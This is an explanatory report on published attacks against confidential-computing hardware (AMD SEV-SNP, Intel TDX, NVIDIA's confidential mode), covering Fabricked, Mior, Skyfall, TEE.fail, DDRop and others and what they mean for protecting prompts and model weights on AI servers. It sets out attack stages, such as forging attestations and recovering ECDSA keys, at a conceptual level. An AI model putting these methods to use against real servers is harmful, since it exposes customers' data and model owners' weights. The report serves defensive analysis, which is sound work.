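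*Heckler* and *WeSee* (2024) exploited interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop what it is doing and run a handler. Hypervisors normally deliver interrupts to guests, and a malicious hypervisor can send false ones. *Heckler* affected both SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. On SEV-SNP, *WeSee* stole a web server's encryption keys, changed firewall rules and opened a shell with full administrator rights. Linux developers put the main fixes into the guest kernel, which the measurement covers, so a verifier can easily check for them.

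TDXdown, also from 2024, interrupted a TDX guest after each instruction and counted the instructions it executed, which can reveal the path a program takes. Intel's security module had a defence against such single-stepping, but TDXdown bypassed it. Intel later corrected the module.

In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check the signature on new microcode (CVE-2024-56161). The check relied on an insecure hash, so a malicious host could load its own microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. AMD replaced the check through microcode and firmware updates.

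*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) exploits simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two threads share one processor core. The attack shifts the guest's stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps temporary data and return addresses, and affects every generation of AMD's Zen processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, bypass password checks and run code in the guest's kernel. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, before the attack became public. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that leaving SMT on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity.

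### A table that has to protect itself

Since late 2025, much of the research has focused on the reverse map table, in which AMD's processors record who owns each page of memory. The table is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its entries protect the pages that hold it, but only once those entries have been filled in.

AMD gives this job to the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small Arm-based processor on the same chip that runs only firmware signed by AMD. The PSP fills in the table when the hypervisor switches on SEV-SNP. It also creates CVMs and signs their attestations, so almost every SEV-SNP guarantee depends on it.

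*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes an attack on this set-up phase. AMD had not fully protected the table while the PSP was filling it in, so one 8-byte write at the right moment undermined the security of everything that followed. The project's website lists Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 as affected, which covers every generation that supports SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek gives the severity as 6.0 out of 10. AMD had released fixes by October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025).

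The PSP also depends on the Infinity Fabric, AMD's network of connections within the processor package. The fabric carries reads and writes between the cores, the PSP, memory and devices such as graphics cards. On an ordinary server, the BIOS and hypervisor configure it and everyone trusts the result. SEV-SNP customers should not trust either, yet both can still change parts of the configuration. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, uses that term for attacks that exploit this weakness. The researchers have published four: Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior.

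### Fabricked and the debug switch

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the BIOS of a server with an AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. A normal BIOS asks the PSP to lock the fabric's routing settings before the operating system starts. The modified BIOS skipped this request, and the PSP did not check whether the lock was on.

The attack also relied on a hardware quirk. The fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices, and the BIOS cannot change the memory rules. But when the PSP writes to memory, the fabric applies the device rules first. The hypervisor could therefore use a device rule to divert the writes the PSP made while switching on SEV-SNP. The PSP reported success although none of its entries had reached the table, and the hypervisor could then give itself permission to edit the table.

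Once the hypervisor controlled the table, it could attack the "guest context page", where the PSP stores each CVM's measurement and settings. One of these settings is debug mode, in which the PSP will decrypt any of the CVM's memory at the hypervisor's request. The PSP encrypts the page, so the hypervisor cannot turn on debug mode just by writing a 1 to that setting. But the encryption does not reveal tampering, because AMD relied on the reverse map table to prevent it.

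Schlüter and colleagues overwrote the encrypted block that contains the debug bit with a different ciphertext. An altered block decrypts to what is effectively random data, so the bit has a 50% chance of coming out as 1. If it comes out as 0, the attacker tries another ciphertext. The expected number of attempts is

1·(1/2) + 2·(1/4) + 3·(1/8) + … = 2.

In 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The guest cannot detect the failed attempts. It cannot detect the successful one either, since a client that checked the attestation when the connection opened saw debug mode correctly reported as off.

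The same access let them forge an attestation. They started a harmless CVM, saved its encrypted measurement, and copied it into the context page of a malicious CVM just before the PSP produced the report. Every time, the PSP signed a report that described the harmless program.

### BreakFAST and Staleus without a modified BIOS

An attacker must be able to install a modified BIOS to carry out Fabricked. BreakFAST and Staleus require only control of the hypervisor, so many more insiders and intruders could use them.

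*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) targets the part of the fabric that holds the settings of every component on the chip. The hypervisor may change harmless settings, such as those of an audio controller, but only the PSP may change those that protect memory. The hypervisor changes the routing so that a PSP write intended for memory goes to a protected setting instead. The chip accepts the write because it carries the PSP's privileges. This is known as a confused-deputy attack.

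Giersfeld and colleagues used it to switch off the protection that keeps devices out of CVM memory. They then turned on debug mode in a production CVM and forged attestations, with a 100% success rate on both an EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135. AMD accepted that the attack was within SEV-SNP's threat model and published an advisory. The full paper, *BREAKFAST* (2026), calls its specific fixes a stop-gap and argues for deeper architectural changes, because other attacks may exploit the same weaknesses.

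Staleus gives the PSP and the main cores inconsistent views of memory without rerouting the PSP's writes. Cores keep recently changed data in their caches and write it back to memory later. When the PSP reads from memory, the hardware normally checks the caches for a newer copy. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *STALEUS* that the hypervisor can turn this check off for the PSP.

The PSP then reads old data from memory while the cores read newer data from their caches. If the PSP writes something, a core can later overwrite it with an outdated cached copy. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge a guest context page, enable debugging in a fully attested CVM and inject code. They also biased the random number generator in the guest's Linux kernel, which could make the guest's encryption keys easier to guess. Most of the relay attacks on attested TLS need a leaked or predictable server key.

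They tested an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135, and the attack always worked. AMD acknowledged the flaw as CVE-2025-54509.

### Mior

*Mior* (2026) targets the same step as Fabricked, when the PSP fills in the table. Dropping the PSP's writes, as Fabricked did, fails if the PSP reads the entries back to check them, which the ETH Zurich team believes it does. The team therefore diverted both writes and reads to the memory of a graphics card it controlled, which could return whatever the PSP had written.

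The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) gives the fullest account of the tests. The attack has five stages:

1. The modified BIOS leaves the chip's memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. As SEV-SNP starts, the attacker redirects the PSP's traffic for part of the reverse map table to the graphics card.
3. The PSP writes its entries to the card, finds nothing wrong and completes the start-up.
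4. The real table in main memory is still partly uninitialised, including the entry that should protect the table itself.
5. The hypervisor rewrites the table's protections and can now reach pages that only the PSP should be able to change.

The attacker must control the BIOS for the first stage and the hypervisor for the last. A normal BIOS would lock the settings before the hypervisor could change them, and a normal hypervisor would not exploit the exposed table. The attacker also needs a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server always has.

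The team then switched on debug mode in a CVM whose settings did not allow it. The PSP then carried out the hypervisor's debug commands, which let the team read and change the CVM's memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In a second test, the team copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious CVM's attestations described the harmless program.

Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional SEV-SNP feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a CVM's memory. It doesn't help against Mior because the PSP decrypts the memory and gives the attacker plaintext.

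The team tested Mior on a single EPYC 9135. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but it had no machine with those chips whose BIOS it could change. It describes Mior as a separate flaw from Fabricked, unrelated to AMD's fix for that earlier attack.

Whether a modified BIOS is realistic depends on the attacker. Many motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so an intruder who has taken over a hypervisor may be unable to replace it. Schlüter and colleagues note in Fabricked that SEV-SNP neither requires nor checks this protection, and that large cloud providers often have their own motherboards. Mior is therefore most relevant to a dishonest provider or an attacker who has reached the team that maintains the provider's firmware, both of whom the usual claim still covers.

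### Skyfall

Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November 2026, recovers guest data that the processor has left in a cache, without tampering with the reverse map table. It comes from a team at ETH Zurich and Google and requires only control of the hypervisor.

Each processor core has a small level-1 cache for recently used data. An address determines which group of slots, called ways, its data can occupy, but the data may be in any way of that group. Checking every way takes time and power, so AMD's cores predict the right one from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address. The core then compares the full physical address to check the prediction.

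Different addresses can have the same micro-tag. If the micro-tag were the last two digits of an address (the real hash is more complicated), a guest's address 4137 and an attacker's address 9937 would both have the tag 37. When the attacker reads from 9937, the core may pick the way that holds the guest's data from 4137 and briefly compute with it before detecting the mismatch.

The Register's *AMD, boffins clash over chip data-leak claims* (2020) covered two attacks on the way predictor in AMD processors sold between 2011 and 2019. AMD disputed their importance. A later group of flaws, Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), became public in July 2025. They allow an attacker to infer data from small differences in instruction timing.

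Earlier TSA work used micro-tags derived from virtual addresses, the addresses that ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* adds that AMD's cores also compute micro-tags for physical addresses and for the processor's internal memory. An attacker can choose a virtual address whose micro-tag matches one of these, and so reach data that none of the attacker's virtual addresses should lead to.

The guest data enters the cache when a CVM starts to run. While a CVM is paused, its register values are in protected memory, and the processor loads them when the hypervisor starts the CVM again. Skyfall shows that a hypervisor can deliberately make the start fail after the processor has cached some of these values. The processor then skips its usual clean-up, so the hypervisor can use TSA to read the values that remain.

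The team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. To get the key, it changed the guest's kernel so that the guest paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not change the kernel without changing the measurement. The team says the attacker could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique for running a CVM one instruction at a time, and wait for the key to appear. This is plausible because earlier attacks have used SEV-Step, but the team's demonstration is weaker than Mior's.

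Skyfall can read a CVM's memory only to a limited extent and cannot alter memory or forge attestations. It also recovered decrypted microcode updates and data from System Management Mode, a highly privileged processor mode. AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Processors tested | Assumption that failed | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 9135 | The PSP's writes reach memory | Advisory and fix, April 2026 |
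| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 and 9135 | PSP writes intended for memory cannot change the chip's settings | Advisory covering two flaws |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 | The PSP and the cores see the same data | Acknowledged as CVE-2025-54509 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | EPYC 9135 | What the PSP reads back comes from memory | PSP firmware dated 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
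| Skyfall | Hypervisor | EPYC server processors | A failed start leaves no guest data in the cache | Microcode dated 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |

### Intel and NVIDIA

More attacks have been published against AMD's technology than Intel's, but the count is a poor measure of which is safer because AMD's openness made its flaws easier to find. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test how Intel checks the configuration of its interconnect, but found the mechanism proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD because it had published documentation and much of its firmware's source code.

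In Intel's design, signed code and microcode on the main cores check that the BIOS has configured the platform correctly, and there is no separate security processor like the PSP. In a review, Google's Project Zero looked for ways a malicious BIOS could break TDX and found none, but complained that missing specifications and source code made TDX hard to evaluate. Giersfeld and colleagues leave open whether confused-deputy attacks would work on Intel or Arm processors.

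Heckler and TDXdown showed that TDX also has weaknesses. TDXRay (2026), by researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, produced a detailed trace of a TDX guest's memory accesses from the host. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues put a TDX guest into debug mode and forged its attestations, but this required a device on the memory bus.

None of these attacks targets NVIDIA's confidential mode directly, but some may bypass it. A host that can read the CVM's memory can read the prompt before the driver encrypts it for the GPU, and could probably also find the session keys for the link between them. The client can rely on the GPU's evidence only if the CPU's is sound, so a forged CPU attestation undermines the GPU's evidence too.

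### Attacks on prompts and weights

The strongest attacks on AMD used test virtual machines, not inference servers. Three other projects did target AI workloads.

TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running in a TDX guest, using only software on the host. The researchers inferred the words from the pattern of memory accesses as the guest split the text into tokens, so they did not need to break the encryption protecting the memory contents.

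HyperTheft recovered a neural network's weights, and CipherSteal recovered users' inputs. Both relied on SEV-SNP always encrypting the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets a host that watches the ciphertext see when a value repeats. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) extended such attacks by having the hypervisor move encrypted pages around in memory, which gets around AMD's practice of making the ciphertext depend on the address. Ciphertext hiding should stop attacks that need to see the ciphertext, but customers have to insist on a machine that supports it and has it enabled.

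Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior would probably work on an inference server without AI-specific changes. They give the attacker general access to a CVM's memory, where an inference server keeps prompts in plaintext, at least briefly. The attacker would still have to find the right data among many gigabytes. After locating the lawyer's settlement, they would need to read only a few 4-kilobyte pages.

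Copying the weights requires extracting more data. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights fills about 34 million memory pages, and the published tests did not measure how long extracting that much would take. On a GPU server, most of the weights may also no longer be in CPU memory after loading.

A forged attestation would be an easier way to get the model. The attacker could start a malicious CVM, give it the measurement of the approved inference server and request the decryption key from the model owner's key service. The attestation report would have a genuine AMD signature and an approved measurement, so the service would encrypt the decryption key to a public key the attacker chose. The host already has the encrypted weights on its disks, so it could then decrypt the whole model. Nobody has published a demonstration of this against a real key service, but each step follows from the results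 of Fabricked and Mior.

A forged attestation could also expose prompts. The lawyer's client software would accept the malicious CVM as the approved server and encrypt the settlement to it, so the attacker would not have to search memory for the text.

### Checking for the patch

AMD and its customers can reply that each of these flaws has a fix or will soon have one, and that attestation lets a client require the fix. SEV-SNP's attestation reports include the versions of the PSP firmware and microcode. A client can set a minimum version for each, as C8s does, and refuse to connect to a machine running anything older.

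A strict firmware version check should catch a host that deliberately keeps vulnerable firmware to use Fabricked or Mior. AMD chips derive their attestation signing key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign a report as a newer version. Both attacks falsified the guest's measurement, but neither team has claimed to falsify the version.

The check works only if the fix is in a part of the system that AMD signs. SEV-SNP does not verify the BIOS, so a malicious provider could ignore any protection that existed only there. As a fix for Fabricked, Schlüter and colleagues propose that the PSP confirm that the routing settings are locked, or lock them itself, before it enables SEV-SNP. They also want the hardware to stop applying device rules to the PSP's memory traffic, but do not know whether this would require a new generation of processors.

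Some protections depend on settings. For example, PowerHooK infers secrets, such as parts of an encryption key, from the processor's power readings. AMD replied that the attack was another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and referred customers to a supported configuration of SEV-SNP. A client therefore has to check the configuration, including whether SMT is on, as well as the version numbers. The lawyer is unlikely to know which settings matter, so someone has to maintain a good policy on the lawyer's behalf.

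Experience suggests that verifiers are often too lenient. Unmitigated Risk notes that in SGX.Fail (2022), vulnerable Intel platforms still had a "trusted" status months after the flaws became public. *OpenPcc*'s client accepts Intel processors marked "OutOfDate". Leniency is tempting because a strict client cannot connect until the provider installs the update.

Updates also take time to arrive. AMD's signed firmware reaches servers in the same package as the BIOS, which comes from the server's manufacturer. When Mior became public in November 2026, AMD had dated its PSP firmware fix to August but planned to give manufacturers the platform firmware only in December. Customers who needed that package would have to wait at least two weeks after the attack became public for their manufacturer to receive it.

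### How long the exposure lasted

No version check can protect a client from a flaw before a fix exists. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, they made it public in April 2026, about eight months later. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and published it seven and a half months later, on 12 May 2026. Some machines will have received updates before publication, so they may have been exposed for less time than these intervals after the report.

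The exposure before the report was probably much longer. The Zen 4 processor in the Staleus tests went on sale in November 2022, and AMD learned of the flaw in September 2025. If the earliest firmware already had the flaw, customers were exposed for nearly three years without knowing. None of the accounts describes anyone using these attacks outside a laboratory, but the guest cannot detect several of them, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no one has.

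Confidential computing also complicates the usual practice of telling vendors about a flaw before the public. Cloud providers often learn of a flaw before their customers because they have to install the patches, but in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they told only AMD about Fabricked, leaving it to coordinate with everyone else. During such an embargo, a dishonest provider could know how to break into its customers' CVMs while clients still accepted the CVMs' attestations as fully up to date.

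The code for Fabricked, Staleus and Mior is public, so an attacker with an unpatched server would no longer need the months of reverse engineering that went into finding the flaws, though adapting the code to a different motherboard could still take skill.

A fully patched machine is safe from the known attacks but may still be vulnerable to new ones. RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, which all broke AMD's set-up or use of the PSP, appeared within about 13 months. The fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior. The ETH Zurich team argues that the fabric's configuration involves too many interacting components to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale. A few researchers at one university found all five attacks, so others may well remain.

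Patches therefore restore the guarantee against known attacks once a client starts to enforce the new version, but they cannot undo an earlier theft. That loss is permanent for a model owner whose weights leaked during one of these windows, while a law firm may care less about a leaked settlement that has since become public. The firm can also limit future losses by sending less sensitive material, but the model owner has to put all of the weights on the server to offer the service.

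## Laboratory attacks with physical access to the server

Someone who can open a server can attack its memory directly. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to record or alter the signals between them. Together the attacks defeated SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, in several cases on fully patched machines. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000.

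### What fast memory encryption leaves out

The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, so an interposer should capture only ciphertext. But the memory encryption in server processors is deterministic and cannot verify that the data is current.

As *TEE Anchor* explains, these processors use modes of the AES cipher that mix the data with its physical address. For a key K, an address a and data m, the ciphertext is

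c = E_K(a, m).

The formula includes the address, so the same data has different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext. Different data must give different ciphertexts, or the processor could not decrypt them. For a fixed key and address, two ciphertexts are therefore equal exactly when their plaintexts are equal.

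Suppose a program writes "yes" or "no" to one address four times, and the interposer records the ciphertexts 9f, 9f, 42 and 9f (real ones are 16 bytes long). The attacker can't decrypt them but knows that the third answer differs from the other three. The answers must be either "yes, yes, no, yes" or "no, no, yes, no". An attacker who knows any one of them, perhaps because they supplied it, can work out the rest.

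The text of a settlement rarely repeats in a way that helps an attacker, so the attack reveals little of it directly. Cryptographic keys are at much greater risk because programs often use them to choose repeatedly from a small set of known values.

The encryption also does not ensure that memory holds the latest value written to it, a property called freshness. If the address now holds 9f and an attacker puts back the earlier 42, the processor decrypts 42 to "no" without an error. This is a replay attack, and it works even if the attacker does not know what 42 stands for.

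The older version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, protected against both problems by varying the encryption with every write and detecting replayed data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version dropped these protections so that encrypted memory could grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large models need the extra memory, but a processor that detects replayed data has to store and check additional data for every block of memory, which takes up space and slows access.

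### Four interposer attacks

A passive interposer only reads the memory traffic, while an active one changes what the memory receives. All four attacks also require control of the host's software.

| Attack | Memory type | Method | Equipment cost | Privileges needed besides physical access | Platforms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Control of the host's operating system | SGX | A key for forging SGX attestations |
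| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Active | About $50 | Control of the host's software | SGX, SEV-SNP | Plaintext access to SGX memory, broken SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Control of the host's operating system | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | A key for forging SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Active | $159 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Debug mode and forged measurements on TDX, more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

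The WireTap team obtained its key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The team then used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for private computation, and received a secret seed that the network gives to trusted nodes.

The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel acknowledges that this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that both attacks can expose SGX attestation keys.

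WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on older servers with DDR4 memory, whereas TDX machines use DDR5. The Battering RAM team told SecurityWeek that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5 as well. TEE.fail demonstrated an attack on DDR5 within weeks, and several members of the Battering RAM team followed with another, DDRop, the next year.

### TEE.fail and the key behind every Intel attestation

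Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand for less than $1,000 and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. Their interposer could observe only one of many memory channels, so they changed the host's operating system to make the data they wanted pass through that channel. They also used the host's control over scheduling to pause the enclave at useful moments.

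They targeted a single enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which Intel signs and which holds a machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel's attestations for both SGX and TDX depend on this enclave. Intel certifies the PCK, and the PCK certifies the key that signs the machine's attestations, so anyone with the PCK can certify an attestation key of their own.

The PCK never crosses the memory bus in plaintext, but the enclave reveals it by signing. Each signature uses a fresh secret number k. To save time, the signing code prepares a table of values, cuts k into short pieces, and uses each piece to select an entry. The table comes from public information, so the attacker knows what it contains. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts, then matched the ciphertext of each value the enclave selected against it. The position of the matching entry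 in the table gave them one piece of k.

Once k is known, ordinary algebra gives the private key. In ECDSA, the signature scheme used here, a signature (r, s) on a message with hash h satisfies

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n, in which everything on the right is now known. One signing operation was enough to extract a key.

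The machine had every patch and the status "UpToDate" throughout, so the version checks that protect clients from the patched software attacks do not help here. With the PCK, the team could sign any SGX or TDX report without running a TEE. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, they could even pass off a processor from another manufacturer as having Intel's protection.

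Intel would need to do more than protect this one enclave better. In a separate test on Secret, Chuang and colleagues did not attack the attestation system but took a private key directly from a node's enclave, which gave them the master key shared by the whole network. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The CVM used ciphertext hiding, which does not stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext off the wires.

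### Passing NVIDIA's attestation without a TEE

Chuang and colleagues also ran GPU workloads outside any TEE while passing the attestation checks for NVIDIA's confidential mode. The GPU's evidence is trustworthy only if the CPU's is, and they could forge the CPU's, so they did not have to steal a key from NVIDIA.

Against the lawyer's client, the attack would go like this:

1. The attacker runs the inference software on an ordinary server and signs a report that describes it as the approved CVM.
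2. The attacker obtains a genuine attestation from a GPU in confidential mode in a different computer.
3. The client receives both documents, finds valid signatures on each, and encrypts the settlement to the attacker's key.
4. The attacker reads the settlement and can run the model on any GPU.

The attacker can borrow the GPU's report because NVIDIA's attestation does not identify the CVM that the GPU serves. The team demonstrated this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX.

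If NVIDIA tied each report to a particular CVM, attackers could no longer use one from elsewhere, but the prompt would probably still be exposed. A fake CVM handles the text before any GPU does, so an attacker could attach a genuine protected GPU and still read everything. The attacker could also obtain the key to the weights, as with a forged AMD attestation. An attacker therefore has little need to probe the GPU's memory, even if it is unencrypted.

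### DDRop and the missing write

Unlike TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic, DDRop drops chosen writes without the processor detecting it, so the memory keeps its old contents. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier equipment for attacking DDR5 was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which a provider might notice. The DDRop device is small and runs at full speed, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say it takes minutes to install.

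On TDX, the attack targets a protected virtual machine's page tables. These are stored encrypted in ordinary memory, and only Intel's security module is supposed to change them. When the host adds a page to these tables, the module clears it by writing empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared, and the processor decrypts it into page-table entries of the attacker's choice. This step succeeds every time and lets the attacker's own CVM reach any physical address in the server, including another customer's memory.

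In one of two attacks, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to overwrite the encrypted debug setting of a victim's CVM until debug mode came on, as in Fabricked. They could then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and put the original ciphertext back, which left no sign of tampering.

They also forged the measurement of a CVM they had launched themselves. The processor encrypts that CVM's control data with the CVM's own key, so data written from inside the CVM decrypts correctly and they did not have to guess. They replaced the real measurement with a trusted program's, and Intel's module signed a report containing the false value.

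TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode detects changes made to one CVM's data with another CVM's key. It blocks the debug attack but not the forged measurement. A settlement already inside a genuine CVM would be safe from the debug attack, but the lawyer's client could still send the next one to a rogue CVM. Model owners gain less, because a rogue CVM could still obtain the key to the weights.

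SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited and that no simple software patch can fix the underlying weakness. Intel has likewise told the TEE.fail team that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. The DDRop team has published its designs and code, so a later attacker could skip much of the research but would still need physical access to the server.

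### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD both say that their products do not promise to prevent such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position on them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation and refers readers to the exclusions in its SEV-SNP white paper. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report, from De Meulemeester and several others, about a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard.

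The vendors have a reasonable defence. In 2020, years before these attacks, AMD published what its threat model excludes. A chip cannot prevent physical access to the server, and full protection against replay has drawbacks that most customers may not accept.

Critics answer that excluding physical attacks removes much of the reason to buy the product. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating three roles, with the cloud provider running the chip, the processor vendor securing it, and the customer controlling the data. An online discussion of the article includes the objection that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. In most clouds, the company the customer wants to keep out also owns the building, so a guarantee that excludes physical attacks relies on that company's good behaviour.

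Chuang and colleagues find the same mismatch in practice. Vendors design server TEEs for data centres whose operator provides physical security, while many applications use TEEs to remove the need to trust an operator. They conclude that users must make sure they trust their cloud provider.

Critics are right that customers need protection from physical attacks, but vendors are also right that their technical documents didn't promise it. Other descriptions, such as the one in the Linux kernel documentation, have been less careful about this limit. The Confidential Computing Consortium puts snooping on a memory bus in scope, and TEE.fail is such an attack. It was easier to call these attacks sophisticated and exclude them when the equipment seemed to cost $170,000.

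### The technician with a badge

C8s deals with the problem by trusting the cloud provider to secure the building but not trusting it as the host. This split can make sense if different people fill the two roles, because all four attacks need both a device in the server and control of its software. A technician without administrator rights can install an interposer but can't use it, and an engineer who manages the hypervisor remotely can't install one. If the provider keeps these rights separate, an attack requires two employees to conspire, or a technician to work with an intruder who has taken over the host.

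DDRop makes such a conspiracy easier, because the technician needs only one short visit and the rest of the attack runs in software. A provider can reduce the risk by sending technicians in pairs, recording their work and inspecting servers afterwards. An attestation doesn't show whether the provider took these measures, so the lawyer has to trust the provider or an auditor.

The split doesn't protect against the company as a whole, because its managers can direct both groups of staff, and a court may be able to order them to. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion, rogue staff and supply-chain tampering as ways an attacker could get physical access. Supply-chain tampering doesn't require anyone at the provider to be dishonest, since someone else could alter the memory modules during shipping.

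Vendors exclude physical attacks regardless of who carries them out, so the exclusion covers attacks by a technician with a badge, who is an insider. It is therefore more accurate to say that a TEE protects against administrators than to say that it protects against insiders. A person who is both an administrator and a technician can carry out these attacks alone.

### How one stolen key harms other customers

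An attacker with a stolen attestation key does not need to enter the provider's building. Flashbots, a research company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, points out that a server in a basement can produce the same valid attestation as one in a guarded data centre.

Suppose again that an attacker takes over the company that runs the lawyer's assistant. Using software alone, the attacker could at most interrupt the service. But suppose the attacker also buys a server with a suitable Intel processor and extracts its key at home. With that key, the attacker can run a prompt-logging version of the inference program on any computer and forge an attestation that reports the approved measurement. The attacker directs the company's load balancer to that computer, and the lawyer's client software accepts it.

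A physical attack can work even if nobody has touched the cloud provider's servers and all of its technicians are honest. If a client accepts any genuine Intel processor, its security depends on the least protected one in the world, which the attacker can buy. Physical attacks therefore weaken the protection against a compromised operator, the part of the usual security claim that they were not supposed to affect.

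The danger is greatest in networks that anyone may join with their own hardware. Several blockchain projects work this way, and some run AI workloads. Secret gave every validator the same master key, so one compromised node exposed the whole network's confidential data. The WireTap paper recommends that such networks stop letting arbitrary participants become trusted nodes. A service that runs only in a few large data centres is less exposed, provided its clients can distinguish those machines from all others.

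### Proof of location and lists of approved chips

Proof of location aims to let clients do this. Most proposals rely on each processor having its own identifier, which appears in the vendor's certificates or in the attestation itself. A thief can use a stolen key to sign a false measurement, but only under the identifier of the chip the key came from. If that chip isn't on the client's list, the client refuses the connection.

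*TEE Anchor* compares several ways to establish that a machine belongs to a particular organisation.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, with a signing key for each registered cloud provider | Works only with SEV-SNP and seems to be for cloud providers only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
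| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security module called a TPM | Adds the TPM's own flaws and a delay of about 300–550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations | Needs costly evidence, such as witnesses on site, and a majority vote to add a machine |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation that signs certificates for its own chips | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

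The extra check in *TEE Anchor* took only about 5 milliseconds in tests on TDX and SGX, and the prototype also supports SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent. The organisation can revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. But it first has to know that something is wrong, which is difficult because a stolen key leaves no obvious trace.

A list of individual chips is stricter than proof that a machine is somewhere in a provider's fleet, because it also excludes the provider's less protected sites. The operator of an assistant that runs on 50 servers could publish 50 identifiers, ideally in a public log. The operator would need to update the list whenever the provider replaced a processor. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks and lists of this kind.

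These methods should stop an attacker who keeps a server at home. They protect much less against the provider, whom the customer may be worried about, because they prove that the provider has the machine. *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines from its threat model. If an attacker extracts a key from a chip on the list, the chip still passes every check until someone removes it from the list.

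A location check can therefore narrow the set of possible physical attackers from anyone with $1,000 to the staff and suppliers of one company. This is probably a large improvement for the lawyer, but a customer whose main concern is the provider gains very little.

### Memory that can detect tampering

Better memory encryption would fix the cause, but it requires new hardware. To stop a passive attack like TEE.fail, the ciphertext has to change whenever the processor writes to memory, even if the data stays the same. To stop DDRop, the processor has to detect old data. Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed to combine these properties with the memory capacity of a server.

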